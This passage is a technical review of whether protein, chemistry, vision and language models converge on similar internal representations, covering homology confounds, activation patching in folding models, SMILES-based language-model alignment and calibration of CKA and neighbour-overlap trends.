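Suppose positions 5 and 12 of a protein touch when it folds, and the fold is more stable if one has a positively charged lysine and the other a negatively charged glutamate. If a mutation changes the lysine at position 5 to glutamate, two negative charges face each other. A second mutation, from glutamate to lysine at position 12, restores the attraction. Over a long period, most of the protein's relatives will have one of the two oppositely charged pairs. In a hypothetical family of 100 proteins, 45 might have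 lysine at position 5 and glutamate at position 12, 45 the reverse, 5 two lysines and 5 two glutamates.

Lysine and glutamate are equally common at position 12, so when the residue there is hidden, a model that ignores position 5 can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct residue, is ln 2, or 0.69. A model that uses position 5 can give the more likely residue a probability of 0.9, which lowers the average loss to 0.33. Training therefore favours a link between the two positions. Many such links form a rough map of which residues touch, even though the model never receives coordinates.

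But the same counts could arise without any contact. If the family had split long ago into two branches, and one inherited lysine and glutamate while the other inherited the reverse, a model could lower its loss just as much by learning to recognise the branches as by learning the contact.

Sequence training also leaves some structure unlearned, or at least hard to extract. In *Structure-Aligned Protein Language Model*, Chen, Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues (2025) trained ESM-2 further on about 117,000 proteins from the Protein Data Bank. The training pulled ESM-2's vector for each residue towards the vector for the same residue in GearNet, a structure model, and away from GearNet's vectors for other residues. It also made ESM-2 predict a code for the local shape of the chain. They then froze the model and trained a small network to predict from its vectors which residues are within 8 ångströms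 of each other. Accuracy was 12.7 per cent higher than with the original ESM-2. For AMPLIFY, another sequence model, the gain was 42 per cent.

If ESM-2's residue representations had already been similar to GearNet's, the extra training should have helped less. However, the shape codes supplied structural information directly, so we cannot attribute all of the gain to the alignment with GearNet.

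### When the nearest neighbours are relatives

The Protein Data Bank contains many structures of the same protein, solved with different mutations or drugs attached, and of its relatives in other species. Shi and colleagues point out that 25 neighbours out of 50,000 structures is so few that a protein's neighbours can be its close homologs, which are proteins descended from the same ancestor. A sequence model would place homologs together because their sequences are similar, and a structure model would because their backbones are similar. The two models would agree even if neither had learned anything about why a sequence folds as it does.

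This effect could be large. In a sample of 50,000 proteins in 1,000 families of 50, two models that captured only family membership would have an expected mKNN of 25/49, or 0.51, by the same reasoning as for molecules with the same formula. That is about a thousand times chance level. With families of ten, all nine relatives would be on both lists, and the score would still be at least 9/25, or 0.36.

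Real protein families vary in size, but there are certainly many related proteins. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) draws some of its proteins from a standard selection of the Protein Data Bank in which no two chains are more than 25 per cent identical. The selection contains only 11,652 chains, from an archive of more than 200,000 structures. Relatedness accounts for only part of this reduction, because the selection also excludes lower-quality structures and any not solved by X-ray crystallography.

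As a control, Shi and colleagues propose comparing every model with a reference representation built from sequence identity, the share of residues that two aligned proteins have in common. The reference would list the 25 nearest neighbours of each protein. If ESM-2 and ProteinMPNN shared few neighbours beyond those on the reference list, homology could explain most of their agreement. Homology would be a weaker explanation if the models also shared neighbours with dissimilar sequences.

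Subtracting everything that sequence identity predicts would remove too much, though. Relatives have similar folds partly for physical reasons, since mutations that ruin a fold tend to disappear. A second test could avoid this problem by keeping one protein from each family and recalculating the scores. The neighbours would then be distant relatives or unrelated proteins, and the models' representations would need to encode some structure to yield the same ones.

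### Tests on distant relatives

Structure usually changes more slowly than sequence during evolution, so proteins can have the same fold even when their sequences are less than 30 per cent identical. Biologists call this range the twilight zone because sequence similarity alone is no longer enough to show that two proteins are related. *In the twilight zone of protein sequence homology* (Kabir, Moldwin and colleagues, 2024) tested sequence models on such proteins.

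Kabir and colleagues tested seven models trained without structures, including the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, which is also in the 59-model study. Like Edamadaka and colleagues, they averaged each protein's last-layer vectors. They then ranked proteins by cosine similarity to a query; a good model would rank remote homologs above unrelated proteins. They defined remote homologs as proteins from different families in the same superfamily, which means they probably share an ancestor. They removed the query's own family from the ranking and repeated the test on sets of proteins with progressively lower sequence identity.

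The models did better than HHblits, an established sequence-alignment method. But when the maximum sequence identity dropped from 95 to 10 per cent, their AUROC fell by 7.6 per cent on average. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen remote homolog ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated protein. Kabir and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned enough about structure to perform well when the sequence signal is weak.

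The fairly small drop suggests that the vectors contain more than close sequence similarity. But AUROC is a lenient measure for this purpose. At the 10 per cent limit, each query had about 21 remote homologs and 6,756 unrelated proteins. Even with an AUROC of 0.9, about 676 unrelated proteins would rank above each remote homolog on average, so most of the homologs would fall well outside a list of 25 neighbours. A model could therefore learn a good deal about distant relationships without much effect on its CKNNA. The high protein scores in the 59-model study probably depend more on close relatives.

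Kabir and colleagues compared the models with a classification made by biologists, not with structure models, so their results are only indirect evidence about cross-modal agreement. Membership in the same superfamily also implies shared ancestry, which could explain why models group those proteins together. Their other definition of remote homologs, proteins with the same fold but in different superfamilies, would suit a cross-modal test better, because shared ancestry would be a less likely reason for sequence and structure models to both group them together.

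*Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* complicates the homology objection. If the models' vectors mainly recorded ancestry, the distances between them should reproduce evolutionary trees. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this with ESM-2, ESM3, ESMC and ProGen2 on 1,533 published trees and 9,586 trees of gene families. They built trees from these distances by neighbour joining, as Edamadaka and colleagues did for their tree of models. None of the models did better than Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences differ.

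Model size does not explain the failure, because Phyla, a 24-million-parameter model that Ektefaie and colleagues trained specifically on relationships between sequences, beat the 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3 by 8 per cent on the published trees. The task is also hard for established methods. A standard alignment and tree-building pipeline scored 0.65 on the published trees, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means the trees have no branching in common.

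These results are evidence against the idea that sequence models' vectors record evolutionary distance in detail. However, the homology objection only requires that the models group related proteins together. If two models both placed 50 relatives close together but got the branching order among them wrong, their neighbour overlap would still be high, mainly because of shared ancestry.

### Inside three folding models

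Lu and colleagues studied ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, which predict a protein's 3D structure from its sequence. Their study shows what happens to a network's internal vectors as it turns sequence into structure, but it does not compare sequence models with structure models, because all three networks perform the same task.

ESMFold starts with ESM-2's vectors for a single sequence, while OpenFold and Boltz-1 use an alignment of related sequences. Each model then uses a folding trunk, a long series of blocks (48 in ESMFold) that update one vector for each residue and one for each pair of residues. A final module turns these vectors into coordinates.

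To find where the models decide on a structure, Lu and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another:

1. Run a donor protein that contains a beta hairpin, two strands that lie side by side and are joined by a short turn.
2. Run a target protein that has two helices joined by a loop in the matching region.
3. During the target's run, replace the vectors for that region with the donor's.
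4. Let the model finish, and check whether the region now folds as a hairpin.

Lu and colleagues also ran the test in the opposite direction, from helices to hairpins. Replacing both types of vector in all 48 blocks of ESMFold produced the donor's shape in about 40 per cent of roughly 10,000 attempts. For the successful cases, they then patched one block at a time. Residue vectors had an effect only in the early blocks, and pair vectors mainly in the later ones. All three models had this pattern, although in Boltz-1 pair vectors had an effect over almost the whole trunk.

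The early blocks move chemical information, such as electric charge, from the residue vectors into the pair vectors. When Lu and colleagues edited the internal vectors of neighbouring helices to represent opposite charges, some of the helices turned into hairpins in all three models. In the late blocks, a linear fit to the pair vectors explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the distances between residues.

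Patching ESM-2 itself rarely produced hairpins. This suggests that ESMFold determines the structure mostly in the trunk, though ESM-2 may still contain structural information. It is therefore risky to treat agreement inside folding trunks as evidence about ESM-2 and ProteinMPNN.

### Fitting and swapping the pair vectors

Lu and colleagues compared the models' pair vectors block by block, using CKA and whitened Procrustes, a variant of the rotation fit that Li and Walsh used. Suppose Z_A and Z_B hold two models' vectors for the same residue pairs, with covariance matrices Σ_A and Σ_B. Whitening multiplies each set by Σ^(−1/2), which gives every direction the same variance. The method then finds the rotation R that brings the two whitened sets closest together and restores model B's original spread. The complete map from A to B is

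P = Σ_A^(−1/2) R Σ_B^(1/2).

The score is R² on test data, which is the share of the variation in B's vectors that the map predicts. The table gives typical CKA and R² values for the middle and late blocks. It also gives the peak success rates when Lu and colleagues patched one model's mapped pair vectors into the other.

| Pair | CKA | R² | Patching success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESMFold and OpenFold | Above 0.8 | About 0.9 | 15–17% into ESMFold, 11% into OpenFold |
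| ESMFold and Boltz-1 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.7–0.8 | 5–12% |
| OpenFold and Boltz-1 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.8–0.9 | 5–12% |

The paper's main text gives a slightly better result for ESMFold and Boltz-1, a CKA above 0.7. The fits were poor in the first block, where the pair vectors mostly encode positions along the chain.

These R² values are higher than the about 56 per cent that a single linear map recovered between interatomic potentials, even though a rotation after whitening has less freedom than an arbitrary linear map, but the inputs differ too much for a strict comparison. As with other linear maps, a good fit does not guarantee shared neighbours.

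As a baseline, Lu and colleagues shuffled which residue pairs went together before fitting the map. They describe the R² as near zero in one place and about −1 in another. An unrelated prediction with the same spread as the real vectors would be expected to score −1, because its squared error is twice their variance. Both values are far below the scores for the correct pairs, so the match is not an artefact of the fitting method.

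The shuffle does not rule out simpler kinds of agreement. Residues close together along the chain are also close together in space, so two models could agree partly because both encode separation along the chain. The poor fits in the first block suggest this is not the full explanation, but later blocks could encode separation more similarly. Shuffling only among residue pairs with the same separation would be a stricter baseline.

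All the models also produce coordinates, so each trunk has to supply information about distances to the module that builds them. If distance accounts for much of the variation in the pair vectors, R² could be high even when the rest of their content differs. Refitting the maps after removing the part of the vectors that distance predicts would show how much else the models have in common.

Cross-model patching is the strongest evidence in the study because the receiving model has to use the foreign vectors. ESMFold built a hairpin from its own vectors in about 22 per cent of cases at best. OpenFold's vectors, patched into ESMFold, were roughly two thirds as effective, and Boltz-1's succeeded in about 10 per cent of cases. Patches between models worked only in the later blocks, as one would expect if they supplied usable geometry rather than just disturbing the network.

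The absolute success rates are low, and the single-block tests included only donors and targets for which patching the whole trunk had already worked. If the cross-model tests used the same selection, a 15 per cent success rate would mean that about 6 per cent of all original attempts succeeded. The patched structures also had low confidence scores, and some had clashing atoms or broken chains. Lu and colleagues tested only hairpins and helices in short regions, so the results may not extend to contacts between distant parts of a protein.

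### Common descent from AlphaFold2

The three models also have similar designs. OpenFold is a faithful reimplementation of AlphaFold2, the structure predictor that DeepMind published in 2021. ESMFold replaces the alignment with ESM-2 but keeps AlphaFold2's general scheme of residue vectors, pair vectors and repeated updates between them. Boltz-1 follows the design of AlphaFold2's successor, AlphaFold 3. All three learned largely from the same archive of experimental structures.

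The scores partly follow how closely the models are related. ESMFold and OpenFold match best, which Lu and colleagues attribute to their shared descent from AlphaFold2, and ESMFold and Boltz-1 have the lowest R². Lu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trunks with different architectures, inputs and training converge on a shared organisation. Their experiments support a shared organisation among these three models, but the architectures are too similar to show that folding itself requires it. They also did not test whether better folding models are more alike.

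SimpleFold, a 2025 model which Lu and colleagues mention, would be a better test because it predicts structures without an explicit pairwise representation. If its residue vectors contained the same information about charge and distance, and researchers could map them into ESMFold well enough to produce hairpins, AlphaFold2's design would be a much less likely explanation for the agreement.

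## General language models given molecules and proteins

ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 share a design and a purpose, which may be why their representations are similar. General language models and interatomic potentials share neither, and training on ordinary text does not directly reward giving ethanol and methanol similar representations. If language models still group molecules as specialised models do, a common design would be a poor explanation.

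### Three language models and three kinds of prompt

Edamadaka and colleagues gave small molecules from QM9 to Qwen3 30B, GPT-OSS 20B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1. Their table of models lists the third as R1 with 685 billion parameters, the size of the full model. The three models range from 8 to 30 billion parameters, so a plot of alignment against the listed sizes would be misleading.

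Each model received the molecules in three ways:

| Condition | System prompt | Form of the molecule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | Detailed instructions | SMILES |
| Blank | One sentence | SMILES |
| Blank Atomistic | One sentence | Elements and 3D coordinates |

The detailed prompt tells the model to treat SMILES strings as molecular graphs and to give structurally similar molecules nearby embeddings. A language model probably cannot rearrange its hidden states on request. The one-sentence prompt only calls the model a "domain-agnostic scientific encoder". Edamadaka and colleagues added it in case the detailed prompt lowered alignment, but they don't discuss whether it did.

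The language models given SMILES aligned strongly with the string-based chemistry models, and aligned with interatomic potentials about as well as those chemistry models did. When given coordinates instead, the language models produced what Edamadaka and colleagues call "near-noise representations".

The coordinates contain more information about a molecule than its SMILES string does, so the format is probably the problem. One sample prompt lists 21 atoms with 63 coordinates, or roughly 700 digits, most of which would change if the same molecule were rotated. Text that Qwen3 generated from a similar prompt also suggests that the format is a problem. Qwen3 treated the list of element symbols as a faulty SMILES string and counted nine carbons and nine hydrogens, when the molecule had seven carbons and ten hydrogens.

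The long prompt could also affect the scores by making the representation depend partly on the length of the molecule's string. In these models, each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so the prompt's vectors are identical for every molecule. Edamadaka and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged the vectors of all tokens or used only the last one. If they averaged, a 10-token molecule after a 200-token prompt would supply about 5 per cent of the average, and a 20-token molecule about 9 per cent. Using only the last token would avoid this effect.

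### Spelling, counts or chemistry

The similarity between a language model's representations and MoLFormer's is not very surprising, because both models receive molecules as the same kind of string. Even two networks that detected only which strings share characters would have somewhat similar representations. The match with interatomic potentials needs more explanation, because potentials never receive the string.

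One possible reason is that the language models learned chemistry from text, including textbooks, papers and probably pages from the chemical databases themselves. *Do Llamas See the Periodic Table in 3D?* reports that the hidden states of Llama models arrange the elements in a three-dimensional spiral that matches the periodic table. A model can evidently learn from text how elements are related, but this result does not show that it uses that knowledge when it processes a SMILES string.

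Counting characters could also produce some of the agreement. For many molecules, the characters in a SMILES string determine the formula, including the hydrogens. CCO has two carbons, one oxygen, and no rings or double bonds, so it has six hydrogens. CC=O has one double bond, so it has only four. A network that counted characters could group molecules by formula, and as calculated earlier, formula alone could give two models an mKNN of about 0.075 on QM9.

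The similar scores of general and specialised string models fit this explanation. MoLFormer was trained only on molecules, yet it seems to match the potentials about as well as models trained mainly on ordinary text. The language models may have learned as much relevant chemistry as MoLFormer. But most of the agreement may instead come from features that are easy to extract from any SMILES string, in which case neither kind of training matters much.

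### Controls that would separate the explanations

Ethanol is a convenient test case because the three characters in its SMILES string, CCO, can be arranged in only three ways. CCO and OCC both represent ethanol, which boils at 78°C. COC represents dimethyl ether, which has the same formula but boils at −24°C. A model that represents bonding should place CCO closer to OCC than to COC, while a model that only counts characters cannot distinguish the three.

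The same idea can be applied to a whole dataset by changing what the language model receives and leaving the potential's input alone.

| Language model's input | What it preserves | What it would mean if alignment survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another valid spelling, such as OCC | The molecule | Agreement does not depend on the standard spelling |
| The characters in random order | Length and character counts | Bonding contributes little |
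| The formula, C₂H₆O | Element counts | Composition is enough |
| The same symbols replaced throughout, such as QQZ | The pattern of the string | Knowing what C and O mean contributes little |
| CCO, but in an untrained copy of the network | The string and the architecture | Training on text contributes little |

Another useful control would be to search for each molecule's neighbours only among molecules with the same formula, so that composition could not produce any agreement. Edamadaka and colleagues ran none of these controls on the language models. The closest published experiments mostly test language models' answers, not how the models arrange molecules internally.

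### Rewritten and disguised strings

Experiments with rewritten strings have had mixed results. In one test from *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs (2026)*, Qwen3-30B with reasoning scored 0.356 on standard SMILES and 0.330 on randomised spellings, a difference close to the margin of error. It scored 0.532 on systematic chemical names and 0.041 on SELFIES, the string notation ChemGPT uses.

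*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models (2025)* found that reasoning models generally did worse on randomised SMILES. One task was to match the atoms in two SMILES strings for the same molecule. OpenAI's o3-mini-high got 52 per cent right when the strings were fully random, and 69 per cent when each started at a random atom but then followed the standard rules. The second method often leaves stretches of text the same in both strings, so a model can match some atoms without working out the bonds, and the way the molecule is written therefore matters more for this task than for some others.

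According to Kenneth and colleagues, MoLFormer is sensitive to unusual spellings because of features that track position in the string. Testing Qwen3's vectors for the same sensitivity would be more relevant to the 59-model study than either set of answers.

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, disguised molecular strings by replacing every atom symbol and punctuation mark with an arbitrary character. They used the same substitutions throughout, so the strings still encoded branches and rings. They also hid the name of the property, removed all mention of chemistry and rescaled the values. They then asked nine language models to predict properties of new molecules from up to 1,000 solved examples.

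For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between predicted and measured solubility fell only from about 0.96 to 0.92. For lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, it fell from 0.72 to 0.35. Once all the information was hidden, none of the nine models clearly beat a simple linear method that used only character counts. Predicting solubility well therefore does not require knowledge of what the symbols mean. The drop for lipophilicity suggests that such knowledge can help, but disguising the strings was only one of several changes.

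Busch and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the datasets. Without examples, the models' predictions matched the first three digits of the true value in at most 0.33 per cent of cases, compared with at least 95 per cent for atomic weights. Verbatim recall therefore probably does not explain their predictions, though looser associations from training could still help.

These results make surface features a plausible explanation for the alignment with potentials, but they don't establish it. The models in this experiment were given solved examples before answering, whereas Edamadaka and colleagues took vectors from models given only a prompt and a molecule.

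### One molecule, several representations

A language model may also represent the same molecule differently depending on how the prompt identifies it. *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) tested seven language models on 896 approved drugs, identifying each drug by its common name, its systematic name or its SMILES string.

A drug's common name worked best for questions about what the drug treats, but SMILES worked better than the common name for questions about structure. Qwen2.5-14B gave the correct medical use for 37.8 per cent of drugs from their common names and 1.2 per cent from SMILES. When asked whether a drug contained a benzene ring, it was right 58.6 per cent of the time from the common name and 86.9 per cent from SMILES.

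ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a chemistry-specialised model, correctly named 62 of the drugs from their SMILES strings. For those 62, it gave the correct use 40.3 per cent of the time from the name but only 3.2 per cent from the string, so the models' errors were not only due to failing to recognise the strings.

Saadi and Wang then used activation patching, the method that Lu and colleagues applied to folding models. They copied the internal vector at the end of a prompt containing a drug's name into the matching position of a prompt containing its SMILES string. At the best layer, this closed 76 to 138 per cent of the gap between the two prompts in the log-probability of the correct answer, depending on the model. Values above 100 per cent mean that the patched prompt did better than the prompt with the name. Vectors from a different drug made the results worse. The models therefore contained the missing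 facts but did not retrieve them when given the string.

This makes it less likely that prose about molecules explains the alignment in the 59-model study. A model might know from its training text that a drug treats pain, but that knowledge barely affects its answers when the prompt contains only SMILES. The evidence is indirect, because these drugs are mostly larger than QM9 molecules and a fact could change a model's vector for a molecule without changing its answer. Still, the scores in the 59-model study reflect how language models represent SMILES strings, and the same models might arrange the molecules differently if given their names.

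### Proteins described in words

Edamadaka and colleagues describe language-model inputs only for molecules, so evidence about proteins has to come from other studies. An early one, *Aligning Large Language Models and Geometric Deep Models for Protein Representation* (Shu, Duan and colleagues, 2024), paired three language models with four models of protein structure. The language models received text about each protein, and the structure models its 3D structure.

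Shu and colleagues trained a small network, called a projection head, for each model in a pair instead of comparing the two sets of vectors directly. Training pulled the two projected vectors for the same protein together and pushed those for different proteins apart. The score is the average cosine similarity of matching vectors minus the average absolute cosine similarity of non-matching vectors. The table shows the scores on test proteins after training.

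| Structure model | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScanNet | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GearNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| GVP | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GAT | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Without training, every score was between −0.035 and 0. Shu and colleagues concluded that there was no meaningful alignment, but the test could not show this, because an untrained projection points the two models' vectors in arbitrary directions. The score would be near zero even if every item had the same neighbours in both models. Shu and colleagues would have needed to apply a measure such as mKNN or CKA to the original vectors.

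The trained scores instead measure whether a projection can find information the two models share. For ScanNet and GearNet it clearly can, which Shu and colleagues attribute to the models' use of geometric details such as angles. But as with other fitted maps, a high score does not mean that neighbours match in the two models' original representations.

Larger language models scored higher with every structure model except GAT. This could be partly because their vectors are longer, which gives the projection more dimensions to use. Shu and colleagues also raised the scores by retraining GearNet with longer vectors, so the trend with size is only weak evidence that larger language models encode more information about proteins.

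Rare proteins aligned worse than well-studied ones. Scientists have written less about rare proteins, so a language model has had less text to learn from. Further training on text about proteins improved alignment, which fits this explanation. Homology complicates this test too, as Shu and colleagues acknowledge. If the training set included close relatives of a test protein, the projection could have placed the test protein by its resemblance to them.

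### Agreement without a trained projection

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B the names of 1,024 proteins and used debiased CKA to compare its vectors with those that ESM-3 computed from the proteins' structures. They kept both models frozen.

Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3 to summarise each protein and averaged its last-layer vectors over 128 generated tokens. Combining the beginning, middle and end of the answer gave higher alignment than any one part. They found the same pattern between image captions and images, where they also measured the effect of generating text. Vectors from the generated text had a CKA of 0.410 with a vision model, compared with 0.184 for vectors from the prompt. Edamadaka and colleagues took their vectors before the language models generated anything, so they may have underestimated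 how well those models can align with potentials.

The agreement about proteins could still come largely from the names. One name in the study, "human sigma alcohol dehydrogenase", includes the protein's family, and proteins from the same family usually have similar structures. The prompt also asks for the family and structural domains, which could make the language model's vectors more like a structure model's. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that asking a language model to imagine a scene made its vectors more like a vision model's. A useful baseline would compare ESM-3's vectors with word counts from the protein names.

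Better answers about proteins are weaker evidence of alignment. In *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave frozen language models amino acid sequences together with worked examples. The examples raised ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, by 7 per cent on average. But the researchers did not compare internal vectors, and they chose the examples partly for having sequences similar to that of the protein being asked about, so a model could do well by adapting the description of a similar protein.

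In *ProtAlign* (2026), Ranganath, Sami and colleagues go further than Shu and colleagues by training a shared space for protein sequences and structures. This is useful for searching with a sequence to find proteins with a similar structure, but the agreement between sequence and structure representations isn't evidence of independent convergence, because the training directly rewards it.

Trained projections can still provide evidence about what frozen models contain if researchers compare them with a suitable baseline. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, the baseline could use word counts from the protein descriptions in place of Llama's vectors. If a projection trained on those counts also scored about 0.35 with GearNet, Llama's score would reflect the wording of the descriptions more than anything Llama had learned about proteins.

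## Whether larger and more accurate models converge further

Large models differ from small ones in depth, width, training data and accuracy simultaneously. This is a problem for much of the evidence for convergence, including Shu and colleagues' trend with size. Researchers have examined it most closely in vision and language models, because many of those come in several sizes.

### The size trend after calibration

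Gröger and colleagues repeated the test that Huh and colleagues ran on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They compared all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the best-matching layers of each pair. They measured how closely each score followed the language models' ability to predict text, before and after calibrating the scores by shuffling.

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
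| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (rotation fit, 48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Calibration barely changed the trend in the neighbour scores but roughly halved the trend in linear CKA. Gröger and colleagues base their Aristotelian hypothesis on this contrast. Some global similarity remained after calibration, as all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure. The trend in linear CKA also remained sizeable, with a correlation of 0.45, so their statement that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase is too strong for linear CKA.

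They also tried a version of CKA that responds only to short distances and found no agreement between the models after calibration. The models tended to place the same captioned images close together, but the distances between those images did not match across models.

### How calibration can remove a trend

Calibration can turn a rising score into a falling one. Suppose the best pair of layers scores 0.40 for a small language model, with a calibration threshold of 0.20, and 0.45 for a large one, with a threshold of 0.30. The raw score rises, but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

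That fall would be correct if the extra similarity came from chance. But a single layer whose vectors vary in many directions can raise the threshold for the whole model, even if a different layer produced the score. Shi and colleagues tested the effect in four families of language models, using the average rank correlation between CKA and model size.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Trend in raw CKA | Trend in calibrated CKA |
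| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia's trend remained after calibration because its raw CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size, while the threshold rose by 0.0063. In the other families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layers in advance, halfway through the models or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any family.

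They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their results suggest that the procedure partly caused the loss of the CKA trend, but they are weak evidence for convergence itself. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so a perfect ordering by size in either family would occur by chance one time in six.

The trends also depend on a routine step in preparing the vectors, in which Huh and colleagues clipped unusually large values before scaling each vector to the same length. Halfway through the BLOOMZ models, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. In this test, omitting clipping therefore reversed even the growth in neighbour overlap, the one trend that both sides accept.

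The results for debiased CKA are hard to reconcile. Its chance level is zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should barely affect it. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06 within each of the four families, but Gröger and colleagues found that the trend disappeared. Gröger and colleagues compared models across families as well as within them, which may partly explain the difference.

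### Broad groups and closest matches

Sample size affects the trend as well as the scores. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of 1,024 images but 0.001 per cent of a million. When Koepke and colleagues used a million captioned images, the trend with language ability disappeared. It came back when they raised the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the larger sample.

Better language models therefore agree more with vision models about the general region an image belongs to, but not noticeably more about its closest matches. For a photograph of a car, a vision model's closest match might be another car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption that names the same make. In a small sample, both models may match the photograph to the same car because the sample contains nothing closer.

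Koepke and colleagues apply this to the calibration result too. Gröger and colleagues describe neighbour overlap as local, but they measured it on the same 1,024 images, so it may reflect the broad categories that also dominate global scores.

Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse of neighbour overlap on large samples is at least partly a matter of scale. Each doubling of the sample would halve the overlap between unrelated models. In their measurements, each doubling cut the overlap by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14 per cent between two vision models, and by less than 1 per cent between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points.

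If larger samples alone caused the collapse in overlap, similar models would lose as much as the others. However, Koepke and colleagues also found that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in their largest samples. The collapse is therefore good evidence that vision and language models differ in fine detail, but it does not mean that their broad agreement is spurious.

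The difference in detail could arise because captions leave out much of what an image contains. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models when measured by linear CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent by the rank correlation of all pairwise distances, a stricter measure. Longer captions evidently do not close the gap, although even 500 words cannot record everything in a photograph.

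### Links without lengths

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing neighbour scores with CKA mixes up two differences. Neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate these differences, the researchers needed a global score that ignores exact distances.

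They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items without forming a loop. For the five molecules in the hand-worked example above, model A's tree links methanol to ethanol, ethanol to ethylamine, ethylamine to propane, and propane to benzene. Model B's tree has two of these four links (ethanol to ethylamine, and propane to benzene), so the overlap is 0.5.

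They used the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration as Gröger and colleagues, and found that tree overlap generally grew with model size. Across the pairs, tree overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN.

They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. If a link has length d_A in one model and d_B in the other, after each model's distances have been put on a common scale, it counts as

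w = exp(−|ln d_A − ln d_B| / τ),

where τ is a tolerance. A link that is 10 per cent longer in one model counts as 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, tree overlap averaged 83, 35 and 5.5 per cent of its original value, and neighbour overlap fell almost identically. Lower scores were inevitable with a stricter test. The more informative result is that the rank correlation with model size also weakened, both for neighbours and for trees. You and colleagues conclude that what converges is the pattern of links, at both local and global scales, and that distances converge much less.

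The local part of that conclusion is stronger than the global part. A minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and three of the four links in model A's tree are of this kind. Shi and colleagues calculated that such links make up about 88 per cent of the tree links shared by vision and language models. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but their overlap showed no statistically clear trend with size among the BLOOMZ models. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures nearest neighbours again, and it adds little evidence that global structure converges.

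### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend holds for later models. They fitted a line relating benchmark scores to overlap with the vision model DINOv2 for the language models that Huh and colleagues had used, then extended it to stronger models from a set of 55. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than their average did. Excluding models with chat or reasoning training did not improve the predictions. The line did better with two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, explaining 30 and 49 per cent of the variation.

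In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result by changing the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, and related the overlap to scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and overlap |
| --- | --- |
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 (not significant) |
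| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to about a tenth of the length | 0.59 |

The shortened captions kept most of the trend, so the quality of a description seems to matter more than its length. The type of ability also matters. On DOCCI, the correlation was 0.73 for ARC, a set of science questions, but not significant for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. This may be because arithmetic depends less on knowing what things look like.

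The two studies conflict less than they appear to. If a curve rises and then flattens, the overall correlation would be positive, but the later points would fall below a straight line fitted to the early ones. The 21 models include BLOOMZ and early Llama models, so some of the correlation could come from the gap between old and new models rather than from continued gains among the new ones. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 images for these tests, so their results concern broad agreement. Even with good captions, overlap between vision and language models was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality.

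### Energy error and similarity among interatomic potentials

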